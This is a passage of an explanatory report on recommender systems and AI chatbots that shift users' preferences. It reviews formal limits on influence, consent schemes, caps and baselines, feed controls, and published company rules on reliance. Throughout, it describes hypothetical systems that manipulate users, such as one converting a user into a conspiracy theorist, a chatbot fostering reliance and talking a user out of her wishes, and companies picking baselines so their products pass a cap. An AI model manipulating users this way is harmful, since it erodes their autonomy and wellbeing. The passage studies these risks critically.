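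Using a fixed scorer does not rule out influence either. Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, gives poetry a high score at the start. A system that optimizes initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores each step at −10. A system that optimizes natural-shifts reward does the same, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

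A myopic system, one that doesn't plan ahead, may be less safe than it looks. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but scored each by the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system ends up behaving like one that plans ahead if the company keeps retraining it and its predictions are accurate.

Forbidding all influence, as constrained real-time reward does, rules out helpful influence too. A personal trainer couldn't nudge Diana to exercise, and a tutor couldn't give a pupil a taste for algebra. Unambiguous desirability is more flexible. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But it then picks between them by an arbitrary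 tie-break, which is a strange way to choose someone's career. And for most changes that matter, at least one version of the person objects, so the system must do nothing.

Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers, so if it is wrong to convert Bob and right to nudge Diana, any formula that uses only those numbers gets one of them wrong. The numbers leave out how each of them feels about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest letting people score the change itself.

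Suppose Bob assigns −1,000 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, who is tired, assigns +200 to becoming energetic. Over ten steps under real-time reward, exposing Bob now scores −200, so the system leaves him alone, while nudging Diana scores 1,000, so it nudges her. But Bob's objection, like any larger initial penalty, only delays the exposure, and from the 14th step exposing him gives the higher total again. His objection protects him only if it is a condition that the system must meet whatever the total.

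### Constructive Alignment's five limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits of this kind. The system tries to increase a person's estimated well-being, but may only use policies that stay within limits on how the person's preferences and beliefs develop. They describe four layers of preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Higher-order preferences belong mainly to the identity layer.

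They also separate the model's learned behavior from the product's design, such as how it presents options or asks for feedback. This helps when something goes wrong, because a company can't blame training for a notification schedule that its designers wrote.

**Coherence between layers.** The system should not set people's wants, goals, identity and values against each other:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

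$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers conflict over what to do in situation $s_t$. The discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can give less weight to later conflict. $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most conflict the designer will tolerate.

**Reflective endorsement.** The person should still approve at the end:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences when it is over. $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if that person would rather have had some readily available alternative.

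**Bounded influence.** The system should not move people's preferences too far or too fast:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

$\Delta(t)$ is the distance between the preferences we would expect with the system and those we would expect under a comparison policy $\pi_0$, which doesn't have to be inaction. $B$ limits the total distance over time, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at any one step.

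**Accurate beliefs.** The system should not make people more mistaken about facts that affect what they want. Kanwal and Tran restrict this rule to matters of fact and exclude moral disagreement. Under it, the chatbot should not let Dana think it understands her in a way it doesn't.

The system should keep a person's future choices open when it is unsure what they want or when they are undecided. If Dana loses touch with her friends, she can't easily go back to them after changing her mind. The less sure the chatbot is about what she wants, the more weight it should give to that loss.

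Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They leave open how to measure each distance, how to set the tolerances and which comparison policy to use, and they haven't tested the limits on people. The formulas are still specific enough to check against the cases of Dana and Bob, and doing so reveals some problems.

Suppose the limit requires coherence between Dana's layers of preference, but her short-term wants favour the chatbot 90% of the time and her sense of who she is favours it only 20% of the time. If we measure disagreement by the simple difference, it is 0.7 on each bad evening. The chatbot could reduce this by making phone calls more appealing to her. It could also persuade her that friendship matters less than she thought, until both layers favour the chatbot 90% of the time and the disagreement is zero. Kanwal and Tran would prefer that lower layers adjust to support higher ones,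 but their formula doesn't require it. The formula also counts conflict that Dana had before she opened the app. If she starts out above the tolerance, the system can comply only by settling that conflict for her.

Reflective endorsement has a more serious weakness, because the person who judges has already changed. At the end, Bob the conspiracy theorist wouldn't swap his ten steps for any alternative, so $D_{\text{refl}}$ is zero and his conversion passes however strict the tolerance is. This amounts to using final reward as a condition. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require approval over a period instead of only at the end, which would help if the period began before the change.

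They could also reply that the limits apply together, so bounded influence would stop Bob's conversion even though he ends up approving of it. That is a fair defence, but it means the cap on influence provides nearly all the protection. If the system can also produce the user's approval, requiring endorsement adds little protection against changes small enough to pass the cap.

Another problem is that Kanwal and Tran call their limits "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, who used it for people's own higher-order preferences. A designer imposes these limits, and users needn't share any of them. For example, someone who enters a strict rehabilitation programme wants a large, fast change, and a novelist may value being torn between two ways of living. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their list is "not uniquely correct" and reflects normative choices. Such limits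 can still be justified, just as speed limits can be justified without being called drivers' preferences. But if a company imposes a limit on Dana for her own good, it should defend the limit as its own judgment and not claim that she asked for it.

### Asking before the change

Ashton and Franklin start from the user's own view. They argue that analyzing causes cannot separate welcome preference shifts from unwelcome ones, since a recommender may cause both. They propose preference-change consent, in which the system would predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about content so that they can avoid films likely to upset them.

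The comparison also shows how much more they are asking for. A film classifier only has to watch the film and describe what is in it, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. Their system would have to know several things that nobody can yet predict well for one person:

- What would this user come to want after seeing the item, and what would they have wanted otherwise? Trials estimate only the average effect.
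- What will the item do in combination with everything else? One kind reply probably changes nothing about Dana. Two hundred might.
- Which changes are worth asking about? A feed that asked before every video would teach people to press "yes" without reading.
- Does the question itself push the user towards an answer?

A company could reduce these difficulties by asking about a pattern of use instead of each item. Before Dana's first week of personal conversations, the app could say: "In a month-long trial, daily personal conversations with an AI made about 13 more people in 100 willing to take personal issues to an AI, and about 9 fewer willing to take them to a person. Are you happy for that to happen to you?" The question gives the average effect because that is what the company knows. If she refuses, the company should offer her a version with a smaller effect, not just a button that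 closes the app.

Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender tell users what preferences it has inferred. If it lists 1970s musicals and the user says that's wrong, it can treat the viewing as an exception. This is much easier because it requires no forecast. Dana's chatbot could ask whether she wants it to keep treating her as someone who would rather type than phone.

### A cap of five points

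The 28-day trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* has enough data to try out a cap. Suppose the rule is that a product may shift the share of users who would take personal issues to an AI by at most 5 percentage points, compared with a baseline. That share rose by 11.6 points among people with personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those with non-personal ones. The difference is

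$$\Delta = 11.6 - (-1.2) = 12.8 > 5$$

so personal conversations break the cap. But the verdict depends on the baseline, and also on which preference the cap covers:

| Conversations | Baseline | More people would choose an AI | Fewer people would choose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Non-personal | 12.8 points: breaks the cap | 8.8 points: breaks the cap |
| Open-ended | Non-personal | 10.7 points: breaks the cap | 3.9 points: passes |
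| Personal | Open-ended | 2.1 points: passes | 4.9 points: passes |

A company that treated open-ended chat as normal use could report that personal conversations shift people by only 2.1 points. A company that counted only the loss of interest in humans could find that open-ended chat meets the cap, and could defend that choice because that loss is Dana's complaint. Meeting the cap wouldn't show that a chatbot has little effect overall, because everyone in the trial used AI, or that it has little effect on what people do, because the cap applies to survey answers.

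Even with a sensible baseline, the cap measures only the size of a shift, not whether users welcome it. Two companion apps could each shift 128 users in every 1,000. In one app, 120 of those users had nobody to confide in and are glad of the change, while in the other, 120 feel as Dana does. Both apps would exceed the cap by the same amount. A third app that shifts only 40 users in 1,000 would pass, even if all 40 wish it hadn't changed them.

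A trial could separate these cases by asking people at the end whether they would choose an AI and, if so, whether they wish they didn't want to. If 14% of the group with personal conversations and 2% of the baseline group say yes to both, the unwanted shift is 12 points. Comparing the groups gives this figure without researchers having to work out which individuals changed because of the app. With a limit of 1 point on unwanted shifts, the first app would pass at 0.8 points, and the other two would fail at 12 and 4.

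The cap of 5 could then serve a different purpose. A total shift above it would not be forbidden, but the company would have to tell users about it and get their permission before the change. That matters because a survey at the end has the same weakness as reflective endorsement. Asking each user at both times gives four possible results:

| Before the change | Afterwards | What the system should do |
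|---|---|---|
| Agrees to it | Approves | Carry on, and ask again from time to time |
| Agrees to it | Rejects it | Stop strengthening the preference and offer help to reverse it |
| Objects | Approves | Don't count the approval as permission until someone has checked how it came about |
| Objects | Rejects it | Stop, and find out why the change happened despite the objection |

Three of these are fairly easy to act on, but if Dana objected in March and approves in June, the system faces the trade-off behind all eight of Carroll and colleagues' objectives. Following the March answer may hold her to a view she has good reason to give up, while following the June answer means the system can gain by changing her mind. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes two dilemmas that both apply here. One is whether an AI should serve what a user wants now or challenge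 it for the sake of their future self. The other is how people can decide for themselves in a relationship that keeps reshaping what they want.

No threshold removes this trade-off, but a designer can make both errors rarer by learning more about why the answer changed. Dana could spend two weeks without the chatbot and then answer again in a survey that the chatbot doesn't run. If she still approves, the system should accept her new view; otherwise, it should return to her earlier answer. This test will miss persuasion that lasts longer than two weeks, and some people will refuse the break because they depend on the product.

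### Who chooses the baseline

Every version of bounded influence compares people with what they would otherwise have become, so whoever chooses the comparison largely decides whether a system has exceeded the limit. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper led by Carroll, defines some "safe shifts" that designers can more or less trust, rather than defining bad ones, and penalises a recommender for moving users far from them. Designers could, for example, treat users' initial preferences as safe, or the changes users would undergo if they knew everything and had full control over the process.

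Nobody can observe such a user, so the researchers instead used an estimate of how preferences would change if people saw random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object to this choice. A random feed is easy to simulate, but it is hard to see why its effects should be natural or good. The best defence of the 2022 paper is that a rough penalty is better than the usual practice of not penalizing preference shifts at all.

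"Doing nothing" isn't neutral either. Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as doing nothing in their clickbait example, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline for people who are already heading toward harm, as in addiction. A lonely user might grow lonelier without the chatbot, and a system that kept close to that path would serve the user badly.

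The company should not choose the baseline alone. Its most convenient choice is the previous version of its own product, which lets influence build up over successive releases. If each release shifts users by 4 points compared with the last, every release stays under a 5-point cap, but the total after five releases could be 20. An outside body should set the baseline before anyone sees the results and keep it the same for every release. It should require at least two comparisons, one with people who don't use the product and one with a plainer version of it. Users should set the baselines for their own personal goals. If Dana asks the chatbot to help her get back to how she felt in the spring, no regulator needs to approve that.

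### Taking back an instruction

A system that follows a user's earlier wishes needs a rule for when the user may withdraw them. If withdrawal is too easy, the earlier wishes have little effect. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a tool for limiting video use, describes self-control software as a way for the present self to bind a future self it doesn't trust. Apple's Screen Time binds that future self only weakly, because the user can click "Ignore Limit" and carry on.

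*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends stronger limits with the story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. The paper argues that a system need not honour a later request for revision if the person making it is predictably under the influence of their surroundings. The story suits Alice when she is standing outside the burger restaurant. It suits Dana less well, because Odysseus chose to be tied up and the singing stopped once the ship had passed. A company that decided which of its users were under such influence could dismiss any complaint.

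An overnight delay, like the one for Dana's lock, is often enough. Suppose 100 people ask one evening to lift a limit, 40 after careful thought and 60 because of a craving. Always agreeing would give in to all 60 cravings, while always refusing would hold 40 people to a limit they have outgrown. If the system waits until morning, and 38 of the careful group and 6 of those who had a craving ask again, it lifts the limit for 44 people. The two careful people who forgot can ask another day.

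A night's delay won't protect Alice from the effects of weeks of soothing, because she will feel the same way in the morning. Keswani and colleagues note that different kinds of preference change call for different solutions. Waiting is the remedy for a craving, but someone who is being gradually persuaded needs a break from whatever is persuading them.

The rule can also treat requests for less influence differently from requests for more. If Dana asks for less, such as fewer notifications or an earlier closing time, the system should act at once. If she asks for more, it should wait until the next morning. A mistaken reduction is easy to reverse, and the delay applies only to requests that would benefit the company. But people can be too hard on themselves on a bad day, so a strict limit should expire after a few weeks unless the user renews it.

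Expiry matters because assistants increasingly remember what people tell them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep working from stored memories, warns of over-adherence, or applying a preference too widely or after it has lost its authority. Tests of these systems reward them for following stored preferences, but according to the survey, none rewards them for correctly declining to apply an old one. A developer who relied on those tests could easily build an assistant that still refused Alice's burgers years later.

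When a user withdraws an instruction, it is better to mark it as retracted than to delete it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that does this for preferences. In one of its case studies, an agent has to avoid answers that rely on a preference the user has taken back. Because the record still names the preference, the agent can recognise it in three different wordings, and because the record is marked as retracted, the agent can avoid using it. The researchers selected the case to illustrate the design, so it doesn't show how reliably this works.

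For Dana, such a record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | After a bad day, suggest phoning a friend before we chat |
| Where it applies | Personal conversations in the evening |
| When she gave it | A Saturday morning in March |
| Status | Active |
| To strengthen it | Takes effect at once |
| To weaken or withdraw it | Takes effect the next morning |
| Expires | In June, unless she renews it |

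If she withdraws her request for help in May, the status changes to "retracted" and the chatbot stops making the suggestion. It should not bring up her old wish every time she has a bad day. It also should not treat the withdrawal as permission to start sending notifications, because she hasn't asked the company to make her want the chatbot more.

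## Building feeds around what users want to want

Suppose Dana also has a short-video feed. She watches a lot of celebrity gossip on it, but she wishes she found gossip less interesting and science more so. The company can already see what she watches. To act on her wish, its designers have to decide what to ask her, when to ask, and how much weight to give her answers relative to her behaviour. They also have to decide who has to correct the feed when it drifts back to gossip.

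### What to ask

Many platforms already survey users about individual posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at a workshop were using such surveys. Only a small fraction of users see one, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. These predictions are rough, and one platform put their typical correlation with real answers at about 0.2.

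The choice of question matters a great deal for someone like Dana. She might answer four common ones like this, just after enjoying a gossip video:

| Question | Dana's likely answer |
|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? | A great deal |
| Are you likely to come back for more like this? | Very likely |
| Was this video worth your time? | Barely |
| How much would you ideally want to watch this? | Not much |

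In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared the first three questions using nearly 200,000 survey answers from 18 countries. They tested whether the answers helped predict if a user would return the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the question about coming back raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other two made no significant difference.

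A company that wants people to return will prefer the survey question that predicts whether they will. But Dana would truthfully say she is very likely to come back for more gossip, and the company would show her more of it. The "worth your time" question comes closer to her complaint, but it was useless for predicting her return. So choosing survey questions by how well they predict return, as businesses usually do, can screen out the ones that would register a higher-order preference.

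### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders around the last kind of question. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each one and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They trained one model to predict the first answer and another to predict the second, using only people's reactions to other posts.

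In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation from a further ten articles, which came from the actual-preference model, from the ideal-preference model or at random. The ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the other was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Apart from the first row, the scores are on a seven-point scale:

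| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the ideal-preference service. But it got nearly a quarter fewer clicks, and they enjoyed it somewhat less.

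A company could lose more than the experiment suggests. Participants could choose only between the recommended article and a random one from a set of ten, whereas someone using a real feed can swipe to the next video or open another app. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. The benefits were similar for those who had chosen it, but on a real feed only those people would get them. Participants also judged the service on a single article, so the experiment can't show whether they would still prefer it after a month.

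"Ideally" is also ambiguous. Someone may ideally want to read a long report because they wish they had more time, without minding their taste for scandal. Some answers to the question therefore reflect higher-order preferences, and others reflect a lack of time.

Later studies have used working feeds instead of single articles, but most examine what people want to see rather than what they would like to want.

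### Asking inside the feed

Khambatta and colleagues' recommender learned about people once, before it recommended anything. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that keeps asking people what they want as they scroll through YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Users write preferences such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games". The extension asks whether a borderline video fits one of these, suggests new preferences when users dislike something, and occasionally summarises what they have been watching.

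Compass also corrects the feed itself. If fewer than 6% of the videos in a 48-hour period match a "see more" preference, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of them. If that works too slowly, it inserts matching videos directly. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference before the user sees them.

The researchers tested it on 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a plainer version. That version let people write the same preferences on a separate page, but they had to remember to update them and press a button to realign the feed.

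| | Compass | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos matching "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

Compass made no significant difference to how much people saw of the content they wanted to avoid. The plainer version also filtered out "avoid" videos, so the study can't show whether filtering works.

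The gap in the first row results partly from the design, since Compass kept adding matching videos and the other version mostly didn't. The gap narrowed over the sessions but never closed. The difference in refinements is more informative. Compass users made 92 refinements, 73 of them inside the feed. One person with the plainer version forgot it existed, and described it as "out of sight, out of mind".

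Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could be due to chance. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because each group had seven or eight people, all recruited through personal connections and from a university population.

Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or the Champions League. Few wrote about compulsive use or the pace of the feed, although the extension gave them summaries meant to encourage such thoughts. Barua and colleagues suggest that prompts inside a feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. If so, they are a good way to learn that Dana likes science videos, but it would be better to ask her at a calm time, away from the feed, to learn that she wishes she wanted gossip less.

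### How much the answers should count

Once a company has both kinds of evidence, it has to combine them. A simple way is to give each video the score

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,B + w\,S$$

where $B$ is the predicted chance that Dana watches it, $S$ is how much she is likely to say she wants to see it on reflection, and $w$ is the weight on what she says. Suppose a gossip video has $B = 0.9$ and $S = 0.2$, and a science video has $B = 0.5$ and $S = 0.8$.

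| $w$ | Gossip | Science | The feed shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.53 | Gossip |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Science |

A company can survey Dana carefully, use her answers, and still show her gossip every time if it gives those answers little weight. Lightly weighted answers mostly help when several videos are about equally tempting.

Meta's published systems seem to work roughly like this. In Bakhshi and colleagues' version, $p$ is the predicted chance that a user would say they are likely to come back for more posts like this one:

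$$\text{final score} = \text{base score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The base score still determines most of the ranking, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the survey can change it. In a 14-day test, users started about 0.03% more sessions and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often.

According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a model trained on the question about matching interests gives well-matched videos a "modest boost". In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. Some improvement in the ratings was expected, because they come from the same survey that trained the model. The rise in engagement is good news for people whose feeds had misjudged their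 tastes. But it also suggests that the survey rarely works against what people are tempted to watch, and Dana needs it to.

A larger weight may cost less than a short test suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite two examples:

- YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
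- Facebook removed some quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users. They were more active after a month and less active after two years.

A team that stopped either test after a month would have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends keeping some users out of each change for at least twelve months. Most platforms don't keep such comparison groups for longer than a business quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. These examples concern quality as the company defined it, though, and people may not grow to like what matches their own ideals in the same way.

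### When a reminder becomes training data

Behaviour can also return through the feature meant to counter it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that wanted people to stop scrolling at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a randomly chosen group and compared them with everyone else in the experiment.

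Late-night use in the chosen group rose 14.75%, and overall use rose 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the ranking algorithm had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When these users responded to the reminders, the algorithm detected their interest and recommended more celebrity content from then on.

The platform had set out to help people go to bed but ended up better at keeping them awake, even if, on one reading, the algorithm had corrected a mistake about their tastes. A designer could reduce this risk by leaving responses to such reminders out of the training data and by checking late-night use some weeks after the campaign. The same precaution applies to any prompt that shows Dana gossip in order to ask her about it.

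### Training a feed by turning things down

If the company won't change its ranking, users can try to change it themselves by ignoring what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) worked out when this is worthwhile. The model builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' two systems, with a deliberate system 2 that decides whether to accept a recommendation and an impulsive system 1 that decides how long to stay with it.

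Shirali gives the example of a person who opens a music app at work to hear calm music. The person is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them but keep them listening longer. The app can suggest calm music or the singer's songs, and it earns more when the person listens longer.

Suppose the listener plays ten songs whenever they accept X and five when they accept calm music. They value a round of calm music at 10 and a round of X at 8. If they accept everything, the app gets the most plays by always suggesting X. To make calm music the better choice for the app, they must accept X less than half the time, so that suggesting X yields fewer than five songs on average.

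Refusing outright is the clearest signal, but a refused round is worth nothing to the listener. If one refusal is enough to get calm music from then on, their running totals are:

| After round | Always accept X | Refuse X once, then get calm music |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 64 | 70 |

Refusing pays only for someone who looks more than five rounds ahead. Shirali's general condition, where $r_b$ is the value of the calm music and $r_a$ the value of X, is

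$$\text{planning horizon} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a} = \frac{10}{10 - 8} = 5$$

The listener would have to look 20 rounds ahead if they valued X at 9.5, but would hardly have to plan at all if they valued it at 2. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts X every time, so the app gets no evidence that they wanted anything else.

Before the app has any evidence about a particular listener, its choice of music depends on how other people behave. Suppose everyone refuses what they don't want. Calm listeners play half as many songs as X's listeners, so the app will start with calm music only if there are at least twice as many of them. In that case, nobody who wants calm music has to refuse anything. People whose wishes are unusual for the platform therefore have to do most of the steering.

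A "not interested" button can reduce the burden even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the nuisance costs the listener 1. They can now press the button and still accept X just under half the time, so the first round is worth about 3 to them instead of nothing. The condition becomes

$$\text{planning horizon} > \frac{r_b - (\ell\, r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a} = \frac{10 - (0.5 \times 8 - 1)}{10 - 8} = 3.5$$

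where $c$ is the cost of pressing the button and $\ell$ is the length of a calm round divided by the length of a round of X. The listener now has to look only three and a half rounds ahead. It helps that they can say what they want without giving up all the music they are offered. The cost itself is a drawback, and at 4 or more the button would be no use. But a small cost can keep the signal honest, because someone who is happy with X has no reason to pay it.

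All this assumes that the app responds to the signal as soon as doing so benefits the app. Barua and colleagues cite earlier research that found negative feedback on YouTube had little effect, so Dana could press the button for weeks and reasonably conclude that it did nothing. The model also assumes people's interests are fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that months of X would change what the listener wants.

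Compass automates most of the work of realigning a feed. It ran an average of 21.5 rounds of simulated searching and liking for each user, while people with the plainer version pressed their realignment button fewer than two times each.

### Controls that platforms offer

Platforms now let users say more directly what they want. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page called Your Algorithm, which lists the topics behind a user's recommendations and lets the user type in topics to see more or less of. The page began with Instagram's short videos in the United States in December 2025 and covered the whole app, in English, by June 2026. Some posts now carry a label such as "From Running", which shows the interest that led to the recommendation.

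Meta's *User Control* also lists "Dear Algo", another way to enter topics directly, and custom feeds on Threads, its text-based network. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (October 2025) described a "Not Interested" button for Facebook's short videos. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people have built tens of thousands of custom feeds for others to adopt, and some have tens of thousands of users.

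Some evidence suggests that plain-language requests work for people who make them. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge in advance which items would satisfy requests, such as one for respectful posts from the other side of an argument. They trained a faster model to imitate those judgments and added its predictions to the usual ranking signals. In a study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement didn't fall.

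*PILOT* (2025), a study of a feed-building tool on the social network Bluesky, found that people wanted different controls at different times. They used quick reactions while browsing and written rules when thinking about what they wanted. They also needed to see what the tool had recorded about them so they could correct the record.

Instagram's announcements don't include how many people use Your Algorithm, but at the 2024 workshop, most platforms reported that only a few percent of users used any control beyond following accounts. One platform had increased use as much as tenfold by prompting people or making a control easier to find.

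Defaults have a much larger effect. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, compared with 35% who kept it on when it was the default. Many of that 35% may never have noticed the setting, so keeping it doesn't necessarily mean they wanted their likes hidden. But the other 65% turned it off, so people can find a setting when they dislike what it does. The company therefore can't conclude that users are content because few of them turn on a setting, or that they endorse a default because most of them keep it. It would do better to ask Dana once, in plain view, than to add another settings page.

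### Feeds that people leave

A feed can also follow people's ideals so closely that they stop using it. Suppose 100 people each watch 20 videos a day, and anyone who leaves goes to a rival where only 10% of the videos are ones they would ideally watch. The figures below are invented:

| Share of the feed that people would ideally watch | People who stay | Such videos watched per day, including at the rival |
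|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 400 |
| 50% | 95 | 960 |
| 90% | 40 | 840 |

The worthiest feed does less good than the mixed one because most of its users have left. The first to leave are also likely to be those most drawn to what they wish they didn't want.

Experiments with chronological feeds show that the risk is real, although these feeds simply sort posts by time and don't favour worthier content. When Facebook and Instagram tried them in 2020, the time people spent fell by 20% and 10% over three months. The share of content from untrustworthy sources also rose, by 70% on Facebook. Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms don't have to choose between today's feeds and chronological ones, because a personalised feed can aim at long-term value instead.

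Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study were slightly more willing to reuse the service based on their ideal preferences, which suggests that a moderate shift needn't drive people away. A company could raise the weight on Dana's stated wishes in steps and stop when she starts to leave, provided it gives each step enough time. It should also let her choose an entertaining feed for the evening and a more serious one for the morning, so that she doesn't have to go to a rival when she wants to relax.

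### Ideals that go out of date

People's ideals change, so a feed that records them only once will eventually be out of date. Some Compass preferences were plainly temporary, such as one participant's request for New York restaurants, which could be helpful before a trip but tiresome a year later. Users of the plainer version made only one refinement in total over ten days, so a company can't count on people to keep their preferences up to date.

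Labels like Instagram's "From Running" help by showing a user who has given up running that the outdated interest is affecting the feed, right when it does. A periodic summary can show users outdated interests that rarely come up.

But if Dana can revise her ideals while scrolling, she may do it in the middle of a gossip binge. The rule for limits on her chatbot would work here too. A request for less gossip would take effect at once, but if she withdrew it, the change would take effect the next morning. Until then, she could still search for gossip herself.

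## Building assistants that respect users' considered wants

A feed has to infer from ratings, buttons and short surveys what Dana wants to want. She can tell a chatbot directly, and it can ask what she meant, remember the answer and remind her of it on a bad evening. But the same abilities could let it charm her or talk her out of the wish. Its designers have to decide which rules it should follow, whose ratings to train it on, what it should remember, how warm it should sound and what it should do when she asks for something that conflicts with an earlier request.

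### Published rules on engagement and reliance

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after the company withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because the product is useful. Dana comes for comfort most evenings, gets it and leaves, so she would look like a success by both measures.

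The statement also sets a general test of whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is a sensible check for harm, but it relies on an onlooker's view of Dana's welfare, and she may object to what she has come to want even if the onlooker sees nothing wrong.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says its model Claude should not flatter people or encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance is bad for them. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the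 person having other good sources of support.

This test is close to a test of Dana's higher-order preference, but the word "would" makes it hypothetical, so Claude has to guess what she would conclude. Claude sees her messages but not her phone calls. She might also endorse her reliance only because the chatbot had talked her out of her guilt, so what she said before then is better evidence.

The rules get harder to apply when another company builds a companion app on Claude. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat that company's instructions much like a manager's, and to follow even unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harmful it could be. An instruction to invite users back every evening has an obvious business reason, and each invitation looks harmless on its own. The rule against fostering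 excessive reliance is a reason not to follow the instruction, but to apply it, Claude would have to notice a harm that builds up over weeks. Anthropic could settle the matter more reliably by banning such invitations in the usage policies these companies must accept.

### Which of Dana's wishes decides

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The Spec now has five main values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

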